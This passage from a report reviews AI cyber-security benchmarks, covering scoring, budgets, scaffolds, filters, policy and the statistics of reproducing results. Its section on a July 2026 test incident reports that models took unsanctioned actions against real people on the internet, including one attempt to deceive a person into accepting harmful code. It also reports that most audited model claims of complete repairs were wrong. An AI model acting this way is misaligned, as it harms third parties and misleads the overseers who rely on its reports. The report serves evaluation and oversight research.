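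Partial credit can also reward a particular way of working. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a defensive benchmark from Microsoft, gives 65% of the points for the final product and 35% for intermediate steps, such as choosing the right logs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.624 in total and OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 0.572. Both earned 0.337 for the final product, so the whole gap came from the intermediate steps. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on the final product but ranked below it overall.

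### When the maximum is below 100%

Testers have to estimate how many of a benchmark's tasks have no valid solution. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. The true maximum may be lower because the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts, so some of their remaining failures may come from misunderstanding the instructions.

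The correction for ExploitGym is much larger, because many flaws that crash a program can't be turned into full control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the tasks were solvable with protections off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all 898 tasks, but 25–29% of those they thought solvable.

The share of tasks that any model has solved gives a lower limit on the maximum possible score. In ExploitGym, models solved 239 tasks, or 27%, across all runs, so the maximum is at least 27%, but this can't confirm a maximum of 65%. Another way to estimate it is to have experts attempt a random sample. If they exploited 32 of 50 sampled flaws, the estimate would be 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50–76%. Even this would tend to be an underestimate, because some of the flaws the experts failed to exploit might still be exploitable.

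Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw in ExploitGym because exploits are so hard to write. Including only tasks with a known solution would be simpler, but models are more likely to have seen those solutions in training. Without a solution for every task, the highest achievable score is uncertain, though this may not matter much for comparing models over time. Epoch AI's combined index of cyber scores gave similar results for any assumed ExploitGym maximum of 50% or more.

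### Detecting and investigating attacks

CTI-REALM was the only purely defensive benchmark among the roughly fifteen in Epoch AI's collection, partly because break-ins are easier to grade than repairs. Demand probably matters too. The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks concern attacks, so companies publish attack scores, and an index needs scores for many models. Epoch AI was also investigating claims about Mythos Preview's attack skills. Other defensive benchmarks already existed, so the low count reflects a shortage of comparable results more than an absence of tests.

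CTI-REALM tests whether a model can write detection rules, which are saved searches through a company's logs that raise an alarm when they find a match. Chakraborty and colleagues took 37 public reports on real attack methods and carried out attacks based on them in isolated cloud accounts, recording the logs along with ordinary background activity. In each of the main set's 50 tasks, the model reads a report, explores the logs and writes a rule that should catch the attack.

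Part of the score for the finished rule is an F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose the logs contain 10 malicious events and a rule flags 16, 8 of them malicious. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 50% and its recall (the share of malicious events it catches) is 80%. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.62. An AI judge scores the rest of the rule's quality. Opus 4.6 came first of 16 model configurations in March 2026 with 0.637, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.71, so 50 tasks were too few to separate it from Opus 4.5. The logs also cover only one to three days, a short time in which to notice that a rule will flood its users with false alarms.

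In threat hunting, the defender looks for an intruder without an alarm or a report to start from. Tests of this skill vary a lot in how much guidance they give the model. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) presents CyberTeam, which leads the model through 30 kinds of task in a fixed workflow. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests investigation across 57 tables of logs from a fictional company, where researchers simulated eight multi-stage attacks. The test that gives the least guidance is probably the most realistic. An updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes this 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues, which gives the model raw Windows logs and no hints. The leading models they tested did very badly.

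*SIR-Bench* covers a later stage, deciding whether an alarm is real. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built its 794 cases from 129 incident patterns. Their own AI system, developed at Amazon Web Services, recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Most alarms in practice are false, so even with these rates, most of the cases passed to a human analyst could be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 alarms are real, the system would pass on about 19 of them along with 261 false ones, and only 7% of the analyst's cases would be real. A benchmark for this work should state the mix of real and false alarms, or report both rates so that users can apply them to their own mix.

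None of these tests covers a defender's whole job, which also includes containing the attack and restoring systems. In March 2026, *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* found no benchmark for complete incident response. It argued that adding together tests of single tasks would not produce one, because real responses combine many tasks.

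### Tests of patching

BountyBench contains 40 security flaws for which companies had paid researchers rewards, called bounties. It scores detection, exploitation and patching separately, so attack and defence can be compared on the same flaw. Every task was prepared by hand, which limits the benchmark's size.

The US defence research agency DARPA used a contest instead. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, systems competed without human help to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. The finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The contest was a demanding test of discovery and repair together. But the competing systems combined language models with conventional security tools, so the results can't show how much the models contributed.

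When tracking models, it helps to know how much of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 920 flaws, using an easier and a harder task. In the easier task, the model receives an input that crashes the program and the crash report, and only has to write the patch. In the harder one, it receives only the code and must find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. GPT-5.4 succeeded 87% of the time on the easier task and 66% on the harder one. Opus 4.6 fell from 84% to 38%, but much of that drop was due to a $10 spending limit, and without the limit it reached 63% on the harder task. A high patching score is therefore weak evidence that a model can secure software on its own.

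### Why a patch is harder to grade than a break-in

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) calls success in attack "self-certifying" and argues that success in defence is not. Suppose an online shop's invoice page doesn't check who is asking. A model proves that it can exploit the flaw by fetching one stranger's invoice. To prove that a repair works, a tester must show that nobody can get a stranger's invoice by any route, including the mobile app and the "email me a copy" button, and that customers can still open their own. A patch that deleted the invoice page would stop every attack, but customers could no longer open their invoices.

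Testers usually replay the original exploit against the patched program and then run the developers' tests to see whether anything broke. Weak patches can pass both checks. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of patches added a guard where the program had crashed without fixing the underlying fault. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes more generally that a patch can pass every replay and still let an attacker reach the flaw by another path. Comparing the patch with the developers' own repair is no better, since a good patch may look completely different from it.

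A broken program can also look secure. If the patched version won't start, the exploit fails, and a grader that checks only whether the exploit worked records a success. *P2Patch* (2026) therefore uses three outcomes: the exploit worked, the patch blocked it, or the test was inconclusive. Timeouts and failed builds count as inconclusive. A tracking programme should use the same three outcomes and publish the number of inconclusive results.

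SEC-bench is a public set of repair tasks based on known flaws, and the official repairs are available online. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks for at most $5 each. SEC-bench no longer separates leading models, but that doesn't mean they have mastered repair. GPT-5.6 Sol may have remembered some of the official repairs, and each patch only had to stop one known exploit.

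*CWE-bench*, from November 2026, is meant to fix these problems together. Its 250 tasks use real open-source projects to which the researchers added new flaws of 185 types, so there is no published fix for a model to have memorised. The model gets the code and a description of what the system should defend against. It isn't told what the flaw is, where it is or how many places need fixing. A patch must block the researchers' exploits and keep the software working. The researchers also checked that every task can be passed with a reference patch, so a perfect score is possible. They published 100 tasks and held out the other 150.

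Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a pass@1 of 67% and a pass@4 of 79%. GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64%. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash managed 58% at four cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, but it cannot separate the top four, which scored within three points of each other. A passing patch has been shown to block only the exploits that the researchers thought of.

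### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared AI skill at attack and defence on flaws with no public solution. They built five software environments. Four involved flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unfixed. The fifth was a variant of a communication protocol that they constructed for the study. Seven combinations of model and scaffold had up to three hours to write an exploit or a repair. Fixed programs rather than AI judges scored each result from 0 to 1.

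| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | −0.52 |

Attack scores were on average 0.16 higher than repair scores, but results varied widely between environments and between models. No system earned any credit for a repair in environments C and D0. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 on attack and 0.23 on repair. On a separate set of cryptography tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

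Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120, and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. Only GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it exploited, but it still repaired three fewer than GPT-5.5 and favoured defence only because it was worse at attack. A tracking programme should therefore always publish both scores, never just the difference. The type of flaw mattered too. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them.

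The study's most useful results concern patches that seemed to work. In 92 of the 524 test intervals (18%) in which the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit still succeeded. Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, so the figure isn't a failure rate for final patches. In an audited sample, 9 of 12 of the models' claims to have completely repaired the unpublished flaws were wrong.

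In another experiment, an attacker could read each patch and try to get around it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch broke the software or never worked. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from defeating a good patch.

In the main comparison, an attack score of 0.6 and a repair score of 0.2 don't measure the same thing, because a repair must also preserve the software's functions. The researchers also used only five environments and chose software that they knew well. In a follow-up with GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.07 across 15 matched pairs of runs, but attack led by 0.17 when environment A was excluded. The study is good evidence that the balance between attack and defence depends on the flaw and the model, but it is poor evidence about which side AI helps overall.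 Outsiders can recalculate the tables, but they need the researchers' permission to rerun the tests because the unpublished flaws must stay private for now.

### The missing test of discovery

In June 2026, Epoch AI could not find any unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test that also covered exploitation, on which Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, caused a crash 80% of the time. The lack of a benchmark mattered because finding flaws was half of what Anthropic had claimed Mythos Preview could do. Counts of flaws found in real software were not an adequate substitute. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many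 of the same flaws with that much spending.

Discovery is hard to test because nobody knows every flaw in a program. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that this biases any score based on a list of known flaws. The bias can be large. In the harder tasks set by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found and fixed a real flaw 66% of the time, but its patch stopped the crash on the builders' list only 22% of the time. Scored against the list, two thirds of its successes would have counted as failures. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the flag in 69 tasks by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. These count as failures under the benchmark's rules, but they show some skill at discovery.

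Another problem with known flaws is that models may recognise them. Newly discovered flaws avoid this problem, but they make poor permanent tasks because responsible researchers report them, and the fix then becomes public.

Several public tests have appeared since Epoch AI's search, and they handle the missing answer key differently. *SWE-Test* requires the model to find an input that makes a program reach a given branch of its code. Testers can check this exactly, although a model may reach the right place without noticing what is wrong there. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) presents AnonVul, a set of 132 real flaws in how applications apply their own rules, with names and other clues removed so that models can't simply recognise the software. *CWE-bench* also requires models to find flaws, but its score doesn't show whether a model missed the flaw or found it and repaired it badly.

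*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with 495 checks of what must stay true in 13 Android apps, whatever flaw an attacker uses. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. One check tests whether that location has changed after the model's attack. A model found a way to change it that nobody knew about when the check was written, and the check still caught it. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws.

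*MobileCybench* partly closes the gap that Epoch AI described, because it is public and was far from saturated in September. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke at least one rule in 54% of the apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone, and in 17% when it attacked over the network. The benchmark is less useful for comparing models. It has 13 apps, so each is worth almost eight percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5, which scored 46% in the same-phone attacks, by only one app. Opus 5 also refused to continue in 42% of its runs, so its score partly reflects its safeguards. In the network attacks, all five models broke into the same two apps. Adding apps would improve the benchmark more than adding checks to the existing ones.

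## Setting budgets, tools and network access

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, with the same spending limit each time. In the first run, the model refused 106 of its 117 attempts and solved 9.4% of the puzzles. OpenAI then verified the researchers' account, and in the second run the model solved 87.2%. The first result alone would have placed Sol among the weakest models in the study.

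A score describes how a model performed under particular conditions. The tester chooses most of those conditions: the token budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts, whether the model can reach the internet, and whether filters against misuse are on. A model's name can also be too vague to identify the version tested. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version AISI had tested first.

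### The token budget

AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its two simulated networks at different token budgets. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount, and showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can get this improvement without any skill by paying for a longer run.

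The 59% seems to be a relative gain. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI reported in April for the same model with 100 million. At that rate, each doubling of the token budget adds about 1.7 steps.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reports that many older models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly made failed runs more expensive. Since November 2025, leading models have been able to make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost around $10 on average and at most $60.

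McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 of AISI's puzzles, with five attempts at each, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At $10 a run, that would cost about $3,550 per model. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a gain of only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of tokens counted as improving. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, the six models tested gained almost nothing after the first 16,000 tokens. Extra tokens probably help more in cyber attacks because the model can check whether an idea worked and then try another.

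Testers' budgets are hard to compare because some limit output tokens and others limit turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues counted all the tokens the model read and wrote. The tokens read add up quickly because the scaffold usually resends the model's whole history at every step. Resending a 50,000-token history for fifty steps uses 2.5 million tokens.

### Why AISI still caps its trend tests at 2.5 million tokens

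AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task in the suite it uses to track progress over time. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which here means how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The cap makes new results comparable with old ones. Without it, recent models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI uses a simple scaffold for the same reasons, and acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more.

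A small token cap mostly cuts off long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Task length and token use are only loosely related, as Mythos Preview's results on the longest tasks show, but a model that fails under a small cap may simply have run out of tokens.

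The token cap also makes progress look slower. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. For the leading models, the larger budget raised the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it is probably longer than any task AISI had tested. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours.

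Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap lowers their scores more than those of older models. A capped score is still a reasonable guide to what someone with little money can do. A tracking programme should keep a capped test for continuity and add a much larger budget to find out how far the score rises. One long run can provide both results if testers record the token count at each success, because they can then work out the score for every smaller budget. This works only if the model didn't pace itself to fit a stated limit.

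AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

### The scaffold

A large budget helps only if the scaffold can use it. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history gets too long, AISI's scaffold replaces older parts with a summary. AISI therefore can't say exactly how much of the gain from larger budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the models. It did find that, with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more than older ones.

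Attackers can cheaply improve on a tester's setup. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes research in which about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of puzzles by over 40%. A plain, fixed scaffold is best for comparing models over time. To help decide whether a model is safe to release, testers should use the best scaffold they can build, because attackers won't restrict themselves to a plain one.

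### The number of attempts and the cost of success

Testers can use a given token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside security. The closest to hacking is probably TerminalBench, whose tasks involve using a computer's command line. With a total of 10 million tokens, models solved 66% of its tasks in one long attempt and 72% at least once in ten short ones. But Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. When the total was much smaller, splitting it didn't help.

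These choices can all be compared in terms of money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one of its challenges, which involved badly used cryptography, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $3.81 / 0.017 = $224. Many criminals could afford that, so a model with a 1.7% success rate could still be a threat. The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average because they ended early, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs.

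These estimates can be very uncertain. On another challenge, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. One success in 24 runs would give that rate. If that was the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success is about $190 to $38,000.

Like pass@k, cost per success is most useful when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Because prices fall over time, Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well. If a model never solves a task, testers should report how much they spent before giving up, because a failure after $2 is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $10,000.

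Cost per success can also help with choosing a token budget. It is high when the budget is too small, because hardly any attempts succeed, and when the budget is too large, because testers pay for hopeless attempts to continue. AISI and Irregular both found that it was lowest at a budget in between. But a programme that always stopped there could miss the hardest tasks a model can solve, which are often the ones that matter for a safety threshold.

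Kassianik and colleagues measured costs for both attack and defence. They gave each model 39 Cybench puzzles and 31 questions from a public exercise in which players investigate two attacks on a fictional company by searching its logs. Models made three attempts at everything, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. These are some of the results:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Reported cost per solved puzzle | Investigation points |
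|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (first run) | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | – | 88.4% |

The reported costs per success are probably three times too high. Thirty-nine attempts at $2.10 each would cost at most about $82, but Opus 4.8's total was $94.58. The totals therefore seem to cover all three rounds of attempts, while the number of solved puzzles is an average for one round. If so, GPT-5.5's cost per success would be about $0.39, and the ranking would stay the same. Sol's figure is the lowest in the table only because refusals cost almost nothing, so cost per success is misleading for a model that often refuses.

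To measure the effect of the larger budget, the researchers recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. On the puzzles, the full budget raised Opus 4.8's score by almost 19 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's by about 10. GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points because it solved most puzzles cheaply. Spending more on the investigation often didn't help. When the researchers doubled DeepSeek's limit to $4.20, it ran more searches, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude that defence depends more on choosing the right searches than on spending more.

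The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. GPT-5.5 gained about 7 points on the investigation with the extra money, more than it gained on the puzzles. The investigation exercise is also old and public. Opus 4.8 earned half the points with only the questions and no logs, so its high score may partly reflect leaked answers.

### Internet access and the July 2026 incident

AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber ranges, because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the investigation that followed, which covered 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, a model had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6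 Sol.

Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. These runs were not independent, because some models used what earlier ones had left online. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person into accepting harmful code. The person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

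AISI had given the models internet access, so they hadn't broken out of the test environment. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. A faulty task normally just makes a score less accurate, but here it may have made the test more dangerous. The mistake doesn't fully explain the incident, because models also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

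AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. In its August report, AISI had said that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and had promised more checks that models can solve each task by the intended route. The new tests are designed to contain a capable model even if it exceeds its instructions.

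Testing a model on a network sealed off from the internet stops it from looking up the answers, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can download tools, read manuals and look up newly published flaws. Without internet access, the model has to rely on its memory and whatever the testers installed, so its score may be too low. Testers can reduce this problem by copying common tools and manuals into the network, though they can't copy everything an attacker might search for. They can also run some tasks with and without the copies to see how much difference they make.

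### Misuse filters

AISI also switched off the developers' misuse filters in the July tests, as it often does to find out the most a model can do. It warns that its Zero Energy results, which also came from models without safeguards, don't show how the models would perform in public use.

Tests with filters on help estimate what an ordinary customer could do with a model, but they can be badly misleading about the model's skill. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts before using any tools. Its 0% score shows that the filters worked on those puzzles, but not whether the model could have solved them. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the filters, and a vetted customer may get a version with fewer of them. Safety thresholds should therefore rely on tests without filters, and testers should report refusals separately from failed attempts.

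Filters may not explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on Cybench. Kassianik and colleagues note that the runs took place on different dates and that OpenAI may have changed something else. In their results, all three GPT-5.6 models also scored 12 to 14 points lower in the second run of the investigation, where they had refused nothing in the first. Account verification doesn't obviously explain that drop. Measuring the effect of filters would require running the same version of a model with and without them at about the same time.

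### Should policy measure the model or the whole system?

Governments mostly regulate access to models. In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the order was issued because of a way around the safeguards, which essentially involved asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without this workaround. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards.

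Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that this was a dispute about measurement. The order restricted two models, but the evidence concerned a model with a particular prompt and task, and there was no agreed way to measure how much that combination added to what attackers already had. They want policy to be based on measurements of whole systems, and they want whoever builds a scaffold to share the duty of testing it. EU law doesn't clearly impose that duty. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and building a scaffold involves no training.

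Riegler and colleagues' main experiment used a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters and a short program containing nine planted flaws. With a scaffold that included pattern-matching rules and hand-written test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two. They also cite another team's comparison of scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks, in which success rates ranged from 20% to 80% with the same model.

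The experiment with the tiny model shows that a scaffold can account for nearly all of a score. The researchers never changed the model, so the experiment can't show how much a scaffold contributes when the model is much stronger. They had also improved their system over five versions against the same nine flaws, and conventional software performed almost all of the task. The model clearly matters too, since newer models got further through The Last Ones than older ones with the same token budget. The comparison on command-line tasks is better evidence that scaffolds still matter for capable models.

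Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models works well enough against typical attackers, most of whom can't build a good scaffold. But they argue that the restrictions are aimed at governments and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once someone publishes it. They also concede that their argument gives a reason to restrict models, because a developer's tests show only what its own staff could get a model to do, and outsiders may get more out of it. If the developer can't tell how much more, limiting access is a sensible precaution.

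Restricting models is therefore compatible with testing whole systems. The case for testing with strong scaffolds before release is clearest for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later builds a better scaffold. Regulators can set thresholds for models, but they need to specify the test conditions. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a rule applied at a 20% success rate without specifying a token budget, the developer could decide whether the model was covered by choosing the budget.

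## Publishing enough for others to repeat a result

A regulator who writes a token budget into a rule still has to check the score that a company reports. The best check is for somebody else to run the test, which works only if the company has published enough about it. How much is enough depends on which of three standards the result has to meet:

- A result is *repeatable* if the same team runs the same test again and gets the same result.
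- It is *reproducible* if another team gets the same result from the published materials.
- It *generalises* if new tasks of the same kind lead to the same conclusion.

"The same result" means the same within the range of luck.

A result can meet one standard and fail another. If a faulty grader accepts any answer containing the word "flag", the team that wrote it will get the same inflated score every time, and so will anyone who downloads it. New tasks with a new grader would expose the mistake. Conversely, a result from a secret cyber range may hold for every similar network, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

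### What to fix and what to release

To repeat its own result, a team needs good records. For others to reproduce it, the team also has to release them.

| Detail | Fix this to repeat the result | Release this so others can reproduce it | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version | A frozen, numbered set | The task list and version number | Scores from different tasks share one name |
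| Container images | The finished image | The image and its hash | A software update breaks the task, and the model gets the blame |
| Model checkpoint | The exact version and test dates | The same | Two versions of a model look like two testers disagreeing |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts and tools | The same | Better software looks like a better model |
| Budget | Caps on tokens, time and money | The caps, and the amount each attempt used | Running out of tokens looks like a lack of skill |
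| Attempts | The number, chosen beforehand | The outcome of every attempt | One lucky success looks like reliable skill |
| Filters | Which ones are on | The same, with a count of refusals | A refusal looks like a failure |
| Grader | Code, and the version of any AI judge | The same, with the judge's instructions | A change in marking looks like a change in skill |
| Transcripts | A full record of every attempt | The record, minus dangerous details | Nobody can see how the model got its answer |
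| Exclusions | Rules for dropping tasks or runs | Everything dropped, with reasons | Dropping failures raises the score |

A container image is a saved copy of the software a task runs on, with every program at a fixed version. Some teams publish only the recipe for building it, which may download the newest version of each program. Anyone who follows that recipe a year later may get a program whose flaw the developers have since repaired.

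To find out whether a result generalises, another team needs to build similar tasks. It needs to know how the original team chose its tasks, what it chose them from and when each flaw became public. It also needs the score on each task, because one easy group of tasks may account for most of a model's success. Without this information, readers can wrongly assume that a result from 41 browser flaws applies to browser flaws in general.

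### Two models called Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to testers publishing results for two checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages of development, under the same name. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger.

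AISI reported in May that it had received a newer checkpoint since its first evaluation. Epoch AI treats the newer checkpoint as the one released on 7 April. If that is correct, AISI's April evaluation describes the earlier checkpoint. Readers can work this out only because AISI disclosed the change. AISI also noted that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what leading models can do, even without a new release.

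Epoch AI now labels the two versions of Mythos Preview "Early" and "April". The score it lists for CTI-REALM, the test of writing detection rules, belongs to the early version. Comparing that score with the April version's attack scores could make the model's attack and defence skills look more uneven than they are.

GPT-5.5's reported results contain a similar discrepancy. Digital Watch, summarising an earlier AISI report, says the model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI's May post says three of ten. AISI may have run ten new attempts, corrected one of the old ones or tested a different version. Luck could easily explain a difference of one success, but anyone combining the data needs to know what happened, because two separate sets of attempts would give 5 successes in 20, while a correction would leave 3 in 10.

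### Six successes against three

In the same post, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed in the long run, so the newer checkpoint's true success rate may not be twice that of GPT-5.5.

A Wilson interval shows how rough the estimate is. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

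(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 6 of 10, this gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. For 3 of 10, it gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The intervals overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't show whether the difference could be luck.

Fisher's exact test addresses that by assuming that the models are equally good and that chance decided which 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to pick 9 attempts from 20. Mythos Preview gets at least six of the successes in 31,060 of them, and GPT-5.5 does in another 31,060. Chance would therefore produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time (62,120 / 167,960). Researchers usually want this figure, the *p*-value, to be below 5% before they call a difference real.

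The counts alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the models differ. A 95% confidence interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's.

Given GPT-5.5's three successes, Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes in ten attempts for the *p*-value to fall below 5%. Thirty attempts per model at the same success rates, 18 successes against 9, would also have been enough, with a *p*-value of about 4%. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, testers would need nearly 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

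A cheaper option is to use more of the information from each attempt. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI plotted the average number completed, with the range across attempts. If AISI also published the number of steps completed in every attempt, other researchers could compare those numbers directly. They might find a clear difference even when the number of complete solutions doesn't show one.

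The comparison between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints has the same problem, because it is also 6 of 10 against 3 of 10. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, adds some evidence that the newer checkpoint is ahead of other models. The newer checkpoint finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts, while according to Epoch AI every other model finished it in 0 of 10. But the gap between the newer checkpoint and any one of those models has a *p*-value of 21%. All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which would not be true if a model could use something left behind by an earlier attempt.

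### When the same benchmark means different tests

OpenAI runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications. There can be good reasons to leave a task out, such as that it won't run on the company's computers. But a model that solves 17 of the 34 scores 50%, and could score anywhere from 43% to 58% on the full benchmark, depending on the other six. To repeat the result, another team needs to know which six OpenAI left out.

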